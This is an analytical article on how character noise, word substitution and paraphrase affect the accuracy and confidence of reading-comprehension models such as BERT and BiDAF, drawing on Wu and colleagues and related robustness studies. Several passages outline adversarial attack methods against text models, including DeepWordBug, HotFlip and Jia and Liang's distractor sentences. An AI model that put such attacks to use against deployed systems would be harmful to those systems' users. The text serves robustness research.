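They also conclude that BERT is more robust than BiDAF with ELMo. BERT made fewer errors in every condition, but character noise increased its errors by a slightly larger factor (2.3, compared with 2.1 for BiDAF).

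In one BiDAF example, the question is "What was used by the West to justify control over eastern territories?" and the correct answer is "Orientalism". Under character noise, the model trained on clean text answered "here" with a stray quotation mark. Under word substitution, it answered correctly, but the model trained on half-perturbed text answered "behaviourism identities". The model trained on fully perturbed text answered "The discourse of Orientalism", which exact match would count as wrong although most readers would accept it.

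Wu and colleagues found that wrong answers were usually of the kind the question asked for. A wrong answer to a "when" question was typically a date or time, and a wrong answer to a "how many" question was typically a number. Such errors are harder for a user to notice than an answer of the wrong kind, such as "here".

### What the confidence results were

Using entropy-based confidence, Wu and colleagues report that word substitution produced the most high-confidence errors after training on perturbed text, while character noise produced the most uncertainty with clean training data. They conclude that someone who wants to make a model confidently wrong should use word substitution.

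Wu and colleagues write in the published abstract that word perturbations lead to more high-confidence misclassifications than the other two kinds, without mentioning the training condition. The abstract of the 2020 preprint doesn't include this claim. In the preprint's results section, and again in 2021, they tied the finding to training on perturbed text. A reader who sees only the published abstract could easily assume that the finding also covers models trained on clean text, which is probably the more common case.

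For BERT trained on clean SQuAD text, character noise caused 4,028 errors and word substitution caused 2,981. Word substitution could therefore have produced more confident errors in total only if the share of its errors that were confident was more than about 1.35 times the share under character noise. If 40% of the errors under character noise were confident, for example, more than 54% of those under word substitution would have to be. That is possible, since character noise did produce more uncertainty, but the written results don't establish it.

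Wu and colleagues' third finding is that BERT was less confident in its errors than BiDAF, a result they call "ideal". This difference may well come from the assumption that BERT's remaining probability was spread evenly, which tends to make BERT look less confident even if the two models have identical distributions.

The same assumption could also affect comparisons between perturbations. Suppose word substitution splits BERT's probability between two places in the passage, while character noise spreads it over many. The calculation would then understate confidence more under word substitution than under character noise, so word substitution's lead in confident errors would, if anything, be larger than it appears in the chart.

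### A higher number of confident errors, or a higher share?

Wu and colleagues also plotted BERT's confidence in its wrong answers to SQuAD questions under character noise. Confidence ranged from roughly 0 to 1 with clean or half-perturbed training data, but was above roughly 0.8 with fully perturbed or combined training data.

Taken at face value, this means nearly all 1,856 errors of the model trained on fully perturbed text were confident at a threshold of 0.8. The even-remainder assumption can't account for so many confident errors, because it lowers BERT's confidence. In a 150-word passage, a confidence of 0.8 requires a probability of about 0.875 on both the chosen start and the chosen end.

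The table combines this with the claim about word substitution. Combining them requires assuming that the claim holds for this model at this threshold, which Wu and colleagues don't state.

| BERT trained on fully perturbed SQuAD text | Character noise | Word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,856 | 2,941 |
| Confident errors at a threshold of 0.8 | About 1,856 | More than 1,856 |
| Confident errors as a share of all errors | About 100% | Between 63% and 100% |

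Word substitution could therefore produce the largest number of confident errors even if a third of its errors were not confident. At this threshold, the share of its errors that are confident can't be meaningfully higher than the share under character noise, which is already close to the maximum. A higher threshold, such as 0.95, might change this comparison in either direction.

The conclusion about word substitution thus mainly reflects how many errors remain after training. Training on character noise removes most of the errors it causes, while training on word substitution removes few. This does not show that an individual error is more likely to be confident if a swapped word caused it.

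Training on character noise may have increased the number of confident errors while reducing the total. The clean-trained BERT model made 4,028 errors under character noise, counting those at all confidence levels. Wu and colleagues don't report what percentage of these had confidence above 0.8, but if it was less than 46%, that model made fewer confident errors than the model trained on fully perturbed text, which made 1,856. An operator who looked only at accuracy would see errors fall by more than half and might not notice that the confidence threshold had stopped catching the rest.

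Oddly, the number of errors fell only slightly between half and full perturbation, from 1,931 to 1,856, yet the low-confidence ones disappeared. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on more perturbed data makes models more confident. However, they report only one result per condition, and results can vary between training runs, so repeated runs are needed to confirm this.

The plots cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether the models were even more confident in their right answers. On unperturbed text, Arendt, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that a BiDAF model they trained on SQuAD was more confident when right than when wrong on every type of question. They reported this in *CrossCheck*, which describes the visual analysis tool that Wu and colleagues used for their error analysis. If models trained on noise are also more confident when right, a higher confidence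 threshold could still filter out many of their errors.

Other clues would have been poor substitutes for confidence as a warning of errors. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict errors from features such as question type, passage readability and answer length. For BERT under word substitution, it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for always predicting the more common outcome. Under paraphrase, both scores were 0.82. The classifier clearly beat this baseline only for BiDAF under character noise (0.70 against 0.58), where training on clean data strongly predicted error. Longer answers were more often wrong on both datasets, but answer length evidently wasn't enough to identify individual errors.

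### Were the three perturbations equally strong?

Character noise changed 25% of the characters, and word substitution changed 25% of the words. If each character has a 75% chance of staying the same, a five-letter word has a 0.75⁵, or 24%, chance of staying unchanged. Character noise therefore alters about 76% of five-letter words, three times the proportion that word substitution replaces. To alter only a quarter of five-letter words, it would have to change about 5.6% of the characters.

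Wu and colleagues chose 25% because Heigold and colleagues (2018) had found that performance on part-of-speech tagging and machine translation levelled off at that amount of noise. This is a sensible way to choose a strong level of noise, but it doesn't make the two perturbations comparable.

The amount of character noise actually applied is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues took their homoglyphs from the list intentional.txt. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021), it contains characters that would probably have identical shapes in any one typeface. IANA's *cross script homoglyphs 01* (2016), a table based on an earlier version of the list, indicates that only about a dozen lower-case English letters have a homoglyph in the list, including a, c, e, i, o, p and s. Based on typical letter frequencies, the dozen or so letters make up somewhat more than half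 of the letters in English text.

To replace 25% of all characters, the program would have had to change nearly half of the letters that have a look-alike. If it instead chose characters at random and skipped those without a look-alike, the true rate was closer to 13%, which would still alter about half of all five-letter words. The method description doesn't specify which procedure the program used.

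Paraphrase had no set percentage of text to change. The rewriting system went through every sentence that didn't contain the answer, and the amount it changed was not controlled.

Heavier perturbation should produce more errors and probably more uncertainty, so the first confidence finding, that character noise made clean-trained models the least confident, may partly reflect how heavily the text was altered. A fairer comparison would vary the amount of damage to each passage and measure the share of confident errors at levels where the perturbations cause the same number of errors.

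### Did the untouched answer give itself away?

Wu and colleagues left the answer unperturbed so that the model could always find it in the passage. Under character noise, this may have shown the model where the answer was. At a rate of 25%, random noise would leave a seven-letter word such as "gravity" unchanged only 13% of the time, and a string of 20 letters 0.3% of the time, so a long unchanged stretch in a noisy passage is a strong hint. The hint is much weaker under word substitution at the same rate, because a three-word phrase would be left unchanged by chance 42% of the time.

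A model trained on noisy passages could learn to locate the clean stretch, and some of the error counts suggest that this happened. BiDAF made 3,732 errors when trained and tested on clean text. On noisy text, it made 3,115 errors after training on half-perturbed data and 2,911 after training on combined data. BERT on TriviaQA also made fewer errors on noisy text after all three kinds of noisy training (5,880 to 5,963) than on clean text after clean training (6,089). Noise should make a passage harder to read, so a model that does better on noisy text is probably using some extra cue.

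The evidence is inconsistent, though. When every training passage was noisy, the hint was always present, yet BiDAF made 3,794 errors, slightly more than on clean text. BERT on SQuAD never did better on noisy text than on clean text. Training on varied text can also improve a model in general, and the combined set was twice the usual size.

This kind of shortcut has a precedent. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. BiDAF's F1 score on these passages was 34.8, and training on similar ones raised it to 70.4. When they put the misleading sentence at the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. Jia and Liang inferred that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the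 usual false answers.

A similar shortcut might help explain why all the errors under character noise had confidence above 0.8. A model that selects clean text could assign high confidence to a clean span even when it is the wrong one. This is speculation, but adding homoglyphs to the answers as well, and accepting either spelling as correct, would test it. If the model's errors then rose sharply, its apparent recovery from character noise would be largely an artefact, as would part of the contrast with word substitution.

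### Errors that the perturbation may not have caused

The table compares the errors of the clean-trained BERT model on SQuAD with the 1,732 it made on the original passages.

| | Character noise | Word substitution | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4,028 | 2,981 | 1,766 |
| Net increase over the original text | 2,296 | 1,249 | 34 |
| Maximum share that could be old errors | 43% | 58% | 98% |

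Paraphrasing added only 34 errors on balance, so most of the errors counted under it probably occur on the original text too. But we can't tell from the net figure how many answers changed, since the increase would also be 34 if paraphrasing turned 200 right answers into wrong ones and 166 wrong answers into right ones. Wu and colleagues did notice that paraphrasing occasionally corrected an answer.

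This makes the confidence comparison harder to interpret. BERT's confidence in its errors under paraphrase is largely its usual confidence when it is wrong, while more than half of the errors under character noise must be new. Comparing only flips would show how confident BERT was in the errors each perturbation introduced.

Some of the old errors may also be questionable. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions from the SQuAD development set and judged 6.1% of them ambiguous, because they either disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or found more than one answer. At that rate, about 640 of 10,500 questions would be ambiguous, and these could account for a good part of BERT's 1,732 errors on the original text. Wu and colleagues found that BERT was often confident in its wrong answers to questions on which the human annotators disagreed. They took this to mean that the model is confident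 even when people aren't, but some of those answers may be as defensible as the official ones.

In the human check, paraphrasing preserved the meaning of 83% of passages, but word substitution preserved it in only 65%. If the checked passages are typical, word substitution changed the meaning of the passage for about 3,700 of the 10,500 questions. In principle, those questions could account for all 1,249 errors that word substitution added for BERT.

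By the same reasoning, about 1,800 questions had a paraphrased passage with a different meaning, yet errors rose by only 34, so a change in meaning often does no harm. But paraphrase never changed the sentence containing the answer, whereas word substitution could change every word of it except the answer itself. A question about what causes precipitation to fall is much harder to answer if the words before "gravity" now describe something else.

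The check can't settle this because the annotators judged the passage as a whole and didn't try to answer the questions. Its sample of 100 passages also leaves a margin of error of at least nine points on the 65%. Jia and Liang tested this more directly by asking crowdworkers to answer the questions using the original and altered passages. The crowdworkers' F1 score fell by 13 points, while the average score of four models fell by 44, so most of the models' decline clearly wasn't due to unanswerable questions. Without a similar test for word substitution, it is unclear how many of its confident errors a careful human reader would also have made.

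## Why does character noise make a model unsure?

Wu and colleagues say character noise makes the models unsure because changed characters produce unknown words. Yet both of their models can process words that never appeared in training, since BiDAF's ELMo component works from letters and BERT works from word fragments. Wu and colleagues suggest that these abilities helped the models recover after training on noisy text. The effect of an altered letter depends on how the model turns text into numbers.

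### One altered letter, three ways of reading it

The question "What causes precipitation to fall?" shares the word "precipitation" with its passage. Suppose noise replaces the "a" in the passage's copy with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The question keeps the normal spelling, and the other twelve letters in the passage's copy are unchanged.

Many older models look each word up in a fixed list that gives every word its own vector. All words outside the list share a single vector, called "unknown". The altered word gets that vector, which retains nothing of "precipitation" and is the same for every other misspelt word in the passage. Almost any typo falls outside the list. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that such lists often hold no more than 50,000 words, while there are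 about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings.

A subword tokenizer splits text into words and word fragments. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, first divides text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning, then the longest continuation piece that matches the beginning of what is left, and repeats this until the word ends. If nothing matches at any step, the whole word becomes the unknown symbol, including the parts already matched.

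The table applies this rule with a small invented list. The marks ## show that a piece continues a word.

| Spelling in the passage | Pieces |
|---|---|
| precipitation | precipitation |
| precipitetion (a typo) | pre, ##ci, ##pit, ##et, ##ion |
| Cyrillic "a", which the list contains as a continuing piece | pre, ##ci, ##pit, ##а, ##tion |
| Cyrillic "a", which the list lacks | the unknown symbol |

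In the last row, the model loses twelve intact letters because of one foreign character. In the two rows above it, the letters remain, but the model has to work out the meaning from fragments it has rarely or never seen in that order.

Most newer tokenizers avoid the unknown symbol. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 widely used tokenizers, 11 of which can fall back on bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. If a character is missing from its list, such a tokenizer encodes it as bytes, so every word has some representation.

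A character or byte model has no word list. It computes a vector from the spelling, so changing the spelling changes the vector, and the new vector may or may not be close to the old one. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked at which words had the most similar vectors after one harmful edit in a character-based model. When "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and when "talk" became "taln", they were "tall" and "tale". They chose these examples because the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

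For the models that Wu and colleagues tested, "unknown word" is therefore accurate only in the loose sense that the model has no learned unit for that spelling. ELMo has no unknown symbol and computes a vector for any spelling. BiDAF also works with word-level vectors, so if the tested version kept a fixed word list alongside ELMo, the altered word would be unknown in that part of the network. BERT breaks the word into fragments, or replaces it with the unknown symbol if its list lacks the homoglyph. Wu and colleagues don't distinguish these two cases in their explanation, and how often BERT used the unknown symbol depends on which homoglyphs are in its list.

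### From a lost match to low confidence

A reading comprehension model finds an answer largely by relating words in the question to words in the passage. In the clean passage, "precipitation" and "falls" link the question to the part of the text that contains "gravity". If noise changes the vectors of both words, that part matches the question less well, and "gravity" gets a lower score even though its spelling is unchanged.

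The softmax function turns this lower score into lower confidence. Suppose "gravity" scores 6 as the first word of the answer and the other 149 words of the passage all score 0. Since *e*⁶ is about 403 and *e*⁰ is 1, the probability of "gravity" is 403 / (403 + 149), or 0.73. At a score of 3, it is 20 / (20 + 149), or 0.12. The last column gives the entropy-based confidence that Wu and colleagues used, assuming the probabilities for the end of the answer are the same.

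| Score of "gravity" | Probability | Entropy-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Halving the score almost eliminates the model's confidence because the other 149 words, though each is unlikely, together hold 88% of the probability in the last row.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if noise lowered all 150 scores by 3, every probability would stay the same. Noise lowers confidence only if it reduces the best word's lead. This is likely when that lead comes from a few matches with the question that the other words don't have, because only the best word can lose them.

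The model can still answer correctly when the lead is smaller. It answers "gravity" in every row of the table, although it is unsure in the last row. It makes an unsure error only when another word has the highest score and that score is low. If "gravity" falls to 1 and "condensation" has a score of 2, the model answers "condensation" with a probability of about 0.05.

### What misspelling did to text classifiers

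The earliest evidence on this mechanism comes from text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. Gao and colleagues tested an attack called DeepWordBug on eight datasets for tasks such as sorting news by topic, judging reviews and detecting spam. The attack first estimates which words matter most to the classifier's decision, for instance by replacing each word with "unknown" and recording how much the output changes. It then alters a letter in each of the most important words, up to 30 edits per text.

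With the best method of selecting words, the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value in a model with a fixed word list, and by 48% in a model that read individual characters. Reading characters evidently gave only partial protection.

Two further results suggest that the word-list model lost accuracy because it could not identify the misspelled words. First, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter lowered accuracy by about the same amount, as expected if all misspellings become the same unknown symbol. Second, correcting the spelling restored most of the lost accuracy. On a set of news articles, substituting one letter in each selected word lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 12.3%, and an automatic spelling corrector raised it to 74.9%. When the attack deleted two letters from each word, the corrector often failed to recover the original, and accuracy reached only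 33.7%.

Gao and colleagues also misspelt words at random, which lowered the word-list model's accuracy by an average of only 7%. On the news articles, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3%. Such a small drop is hard to believe, because the articles averaged 41 words and 30 random misspellings should have changed most of those words. The random version probably altered fewer words than intended, so it is weak evidence that untargeted noise is harmless.

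The findings on confidence point in the opposite direction from those of Wu and colleagues. In a spam detection test, Gao and colleagues report that 90% of the altered emails made the word-list model give a wrong answer with a probability above 0.9. The model still classified 48% of the altered emails correctly, so the 90% must refer only to the emails that fooled it. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would still let most of these errors through. One email about mapping a Texas gas system went from a spam score of 0.00 to 1.00 after misspellings such as "texma" and "ststem".

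Ebrahimi and colleagues found confident errors in a character-based classifier that sorted news into four topics. Their attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible character change would increase the model's error, then searches for changes that work well together, altering at most 10% of the characters. It made the model give a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Human accuracy on altered articles fell by less than two percentage points, so the texts had mostly kept their meaning.

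### Changing only the tokenizer

Gao and colleagues compared models that differed in much more than how they read words. Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 language models with the same architecture, training data sources and number of training steps. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the vectors for its tokens. Tokens that appear in more than one model's vocabulary started training with the same vectors. The remaining difference was that some tokenizers fit more text into each token, so their models were trained on more text. A check with matched amounts of text gave similar patterns of robustness.

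The test used easy multiple-choice questions with four options, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers then altered them in ways that real users might. The scores below are relative drops in accuracy, so 0.15 means a model lost 15% of the accuracy it had on the original questions. "Noise" includes typos, missing letters, spacing errors and mistakes from scanning.

| Tokenizer | How it handles missing characters | Drop from English noise | Drop from English homoglyphs |
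|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Ignores them | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ByT5 | Reads bytes throughout | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Multilingual BERT | Unknown symbol | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 | Falls back on bytes | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Aya | Falls back on bytes | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The unknown symbol doesn't seem to be the main problem. If it were, multilingual BERT's tokenizer should have done worst on homoglyphs, but it did better than average. The Aya tokenizer, which can represent every character, lost more than three times as much performance as multilingual BERT's. Representing every character evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can interpret the altered word, since a string of bytes or rare fragments may be as uninformative as the unknown symbol.

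These differences are based on few questions, though. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples for 42 kinds of change, or about 28 per kind, so the gap between 0.06 and 0.08 is less than one question. The gap between 0.08 and 0.28 is five or six questions, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive.

Fragmentation had a clearer effect outside English, where noise lowered accuracy by an average of 0.21. For example, after a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produced "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which is a useful part of the phrase. A byte model reads nearly the same sequence with or without the error. ByT5, which is a byte model, had one of the smallest drops under non-English noise (0.18), but in English it was only slightly better than average.

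The tokenizer can also remove some of the damage before the model reads the text. XGLM's tokenizer converts many decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, into ordinary ones. XGLM's accuracy on text with these characters fell by 0.11, compared with an average drop of 0.53. This conversion does not turn a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as separate letters rather than variants of one letter.

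Larger models were not much more robust. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their average drops in accuracy across all kinds of change were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. These results show that character noise damages the reading of words in modern tokenizers too. They all measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models had low confidence in their wrong answers.

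### What happens inside a language model

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, come closer to measuring confidence. They altered 300 passages from Wikipedia articles in six ways and ran them through four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The models predicted the next token in each passage rather than answering questions. The main measure is negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On clean text GPT-2 scored 3.92, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2%.

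| Change to the text | 5% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At 5%, character noise was by far the most disruptive, with a score of 6.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.2%. At 30%, random tokens and random words had overtaken it, and at 50% shuffling had too. But the percentages count characters in the first two rows and words or tokens in the others, so the doses are unequal, as they were in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, so it is fairer to compare the 6.10 for random characters with the 30% column, where random words scored 7.38 and synonyms 5.43.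 When roughly as many words are damaged, a misspelt word seems to disturb GPT-2 more than a synonym but less than an unrelated word.

A model can get a high score in this table even when it is almost certain of its prediction. If GPT-2 gives "gravity" a probability of 0.98, but the next token is a random one to which it gave 0.00001, the loss for that token is 11.5. The scores appear to cover the altered text, so random tokens, which are impossible to predict, raise them. Scoring the altered text may also explain why the score for character noise fell as the noise rose from 30% to 50%. Heavily corrupted text probably breaks into single characters, and guessing one of a few dozen characters is easier than guessing one of thousands of words.

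Chan and colleagues also looked for changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Some of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it, which resembles the matching of question and passage described above. With 30% of the text altered, the heads that acted most strongly as induction heads on clean test sequences tended to spread their attention more widely. The rank correlation was 0.27 for random characters, 0.31 for typos and 0.57 for random tokens.

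This fits the idea that a perturbation weakens matching, but it isn't specific to misspelling, since the correlation was about twice as strong for random tokens. It is also only a correlation across heads, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that it shows a cause. A direct test would measure a reading comprehension model's attention between the question and the altered passage, along with the model's confidence in its answer.

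### When strange input leaves confidence high

Unfamiliar input doesn't always lower a model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that a model is often confident even when a question makes no sense. They used DrQA, a reading comprehension model trained on SQuAD. They left the passage unchanged and shortened each question by repeatedly removing one of the words that seemed to matter least to the model, as long as it still chose exactly the same answer span.

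The shortest versions of the questions averaged only 2.27 words. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. But confidence fell slightly overall on SQuAD, and it rose overall only for a model that answered questions about pictures.

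People were much worse at answering the shortened SQuAD questions. In a sample of 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, shortening the questions reduced human F1 from 80.6 to 31.7.

In another example, the passage says that the Panthers practised at one place and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's probabilities for the start and end of the answer barely moved, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. When the question was cut to "Where did practice Super?", they were still 0.93 and 0.90. They fell to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" was removed. The model evidently relied heavily on "Where" and little on the team's name.

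Feng and colleagues chose each deletion to leave the answer unchanged and to affect the model as little as possible. Their examples therefore show that nonsense *can* leave confidence high, but give little evidence of how often random damage would do so. They also removed words from the question, while Wu and colleagues misspelt words in the passage.

Mathematically, strange input need not lower a model's confidence. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers sometimes gave highly confident predictions for pure noise. That work attributed the confidence to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model without constant terms, doubling every input value doubles every score. If one of 150 words scores 3 higher than each of the others, its probability is 0.12. Doubling the input moves it further from anything in the training data, but raises the lead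 to 6 and the probability to 0.73. Tripling it raises the probability to 0.98.

This argument applies less directly to text. A misspelling replaces one set of learned token vectors with another and doesn't multiply anything by a large number, and models such as BERT also rescale their internal values at every layer. But the argument still shows that softmax has no built-in way to detect an unfamiliar input, because it converts differences between scores into probabilities regardless of what caused them.

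### What decides which way confidence goes

A perturbation can weaken the evidence for the right answer, strengthen the evidence for a wrong one, or both. The example below uses the same 150-word passage, where every word except "gravity" and "condensation" has a score of 0.

| | Score of "gravity" | Score of "condensation" | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passage | 6 | 2 | gravity | 0.72 |
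| Evidence for "gravity" lost | 1 | 2 | condensation | 0.05 |
| Evidence also gained by "condensation" | 1 | 6 | condensation | 0.73 |

The second row is an unsure error and the third a confident one, though "gravity" has lost the same amount in both. Random misspelling mostly produces unsure errors, because it destroys matches throughout the passage and doesn't tend to strengthen any one rival. With homoglyphs in 25% of the characters, a model trained on clean text would have few clues of any kind left, so uncertainty should be widespread.

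A model can still treat an altered word as evidence for something else. In the emails that Gao and colleagues used, about 70% of the occurrences of the unknown symbol were in spam. Misspelling a word could therefore remove a clue that an email was genuine and add one that it was spam, which helps explain why the model could be so sure of its errors. In a character-based model, "loral" may have much the same effect as "moral", so the typo works like a substituted word.

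Attackers deliberately look for these cases. Chan and colleagues compared random replacement tokens with tokens chosen by a version of HotFlip. With 30% of tokens eligible for change, GPT-2 scored 8.52 for the random tokens and 11.03 for the chosen ones, and the chosen tokens were also more disruptive in the other five models. Both methods replaced tokens at the same positions, so the difference came entirely from which tokens were used. An average over random noise is therefore a poor guide to the confidence of errors that an attacker selects.

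The number of possible answers matters as well. Suppose that one option leads all the others by 3 points.

| Number of options | Probability of the leading option |
|---|---|
| 2 (spam or not) | 0.95 |
| 4 (news topics) | 0.87 |
| 150 (words in a passage) | 0.12 |

A spam filter chooses between two options, so its wrong answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. In a 150-word passage, the most probable word can have a probability below 0.01. Different models use different ranges of scores, so the table can't be applied directly to published results. Still, the table suggests that the confident errors in the work of Gao and of Ebrahimi occur partly because the models have few options, and that the same damage could easily leave a reading comprehension model unsure.

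Finally, a model's response to strange input depends on its training. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability and includes no nonsense questions on which it should be unsure. Feng and colleagues added such questions, taken from their own shortened examples, and trained DrQA to spread its probability widely across possible answers to them. Accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. After this training, the shortest version of the Tesla question that still produced the same answer was "spend Astor money on?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions instead did not help.

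Training on noisy passages rewards the model for finding the right answer despite the misspellings, so it learns the misspelled forms and can again match them to words in the question. This training doesn't teach the model to be less sure when a passage is damaged, which may be why BERT was confident in the errors it still made under character noise afterward.

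## Why can a swapped word or a reworded sentence leave a model sure of a wrong answer?

When word substitution turns "forces" into "troops" in a physics passage, the model already has a vector for "troops", learned from ordinary sentences, and the word can match a word in the question as strongly as any other. A misspelt word, by contrast, may reach the model as odd fragments. A language model that predicts text word by word would probably give the altered sentence a low probability, but a reading comprehension model has no output that measures how plausible a sentence is. It scores spans by how well they fit the question, so a span in a nonsensical sentence can still score very high.

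### Neighbours that mean the opposite

The GloVe neighbours that Wu and colleagues used as replacements can even be opposites, because opposites often appear in similar contexts. A road can run east or west, and a hotel can be expensive or inexpensive, with much the same words around either word. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of three words.

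| Word | Nearest neighbours in GloVe |
|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England |

"Pricey" could replace "expensive" in most passages without changing the meaning. But replacing "east" with "west" reverses a fact, and changing "British general" to "American general" makes the sentence about a different person, even though both sentences remain grammatical.

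Mrkšić and colleagues measured the problem with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning alone. GloVe's ranking correlated at 0.41 with the human ranking, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators. Pushing apart the vectors of opposites listed in the dictionary database WordNet raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, and also pulling known synonyms together raised it to 0.58. Opposites therefore account for a good part, but not all, of the mismatch.

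The physics sentence shows two other causes. GloVe has one vector per spelling, so "forces" has the same vector in physics as it does in military writing. The military sense is probably more common in GloVe's training text, which would explain "troops". "Microscopic" and "insects" are different parts of speech, and presumably became neighbours because both appear in writing about small living things.

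*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* used GloVe neighbours to change meaning rather than preserve it. Jia and Liang wanted sentences that resemble a question without answering it, so they replaced names and numbers with near neighbours of the same part of speech, such as "NBC" for "ABC". Much the same operation probably didn't usually preserve meaning in the passages that Wu and colleagues altered.

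### Misreading a passage, or reading a changed one

Some errors after a substitution are misreadings, while others are correct readings of a passage whose meaning has changed.

An invented passage reads "The eastern fort opened in 1607 and the northern fort in 1632." The question is "When did the eastern fort open?" and the correct answer is 1607.

| Substitution | Answer the passage now supports | If the model answers "1607" | If the model answers "1632" |
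|---|---|---|---|
| "fort" becomes "fortress" | 1607 | Right | Wrong, and a real error |
| "eastern" becomes "western" | None | Right, without support | Wrong, without support |
| "eastern" and "northern" change places | 1632 | Right, but a misreading | Wrong, but a correct reading |

In the last row, if a model reads well and answers "1632" with a confidence of 0.95, its answer counts as a confident error, while a model that overlooks the change gets credit. In the middle row, the ideal response is low confidence in any answer, but training on the first version of SQuAD never teaches a model to respond that way.

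When Wu and colleagues had people check passages with substituted words, about a third had lost their meaning. The proportion is probably higher among the passages that led to errors, since a change of meaning makes a wrong answer more likely. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found a similar pattern when a model classified film reviews as positive or negative. They asked 43 people to swap words in 170 reviews to change the classifier's verdict but not a human reader's. About half the attempts changed the classifier's verdict. Independent readers then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The original sentiment remained in 90% of the reviews where the classifier had kept its verdict, but in only 58% of those where the verdict had changed. The classifier was arguably right in the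 other 42% of these apparent successes.

Four automated word-swapping methods did better, and 82% to 93% of their successes kept the original sentiment. But these methods generally choose replacements more carefully than searching for the nearest GloVe neighbour does. TextFooler, for example, checks the part of speech and the similarity of the whole text.

Models that answer wrongly on a changed passage sometimes read it poorly. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2021) tested 12 configurations of extractive models on text whose meaning had been deliberately changed, and the models consistently struggled to process it correctly.

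Changed passages may also help explain why training on substituted words helped so little. A model can learn to read a homoglyph because it stands for one letter, but the passage often doesn't show whether "troops" has replaced "forces" or is the original word. The training data also keep the original answer as the target even when the substitutions have removed the support for it, so training rewards the model for giving a high probability to an answer that the passage doesn't justify. This explanation would fit the finding that word substitution produced the most high-confidence errors after such training, but Wu and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to train only on altered passages that still support their answers and see whether confidence in the remaining errors falls.

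### Matching words instead of reading

A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and picking something nearby of the right type, such as a date for "when" or a place for "where". This shortcut leads to what Jia and Liang call overstability, in which a model treats two sentences alike because they share most of their words, even if they state different facts. An oversensitive model has the opposite weakness and changes its answer after a harmless edit.

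In one example, the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raised money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The distractor, a sentence added to mislead the model, is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881".

Suppose a model gives a candidate answer 2 points (an invented number) for each important question word near it, and somewhat fewer for a nearby word with a similar vector.

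| Word in the question | Points for "Prague" | Points for "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|
| city | 0 | 2 |
| Tesla | 2 | 1.6 ("Tadakatsu") |
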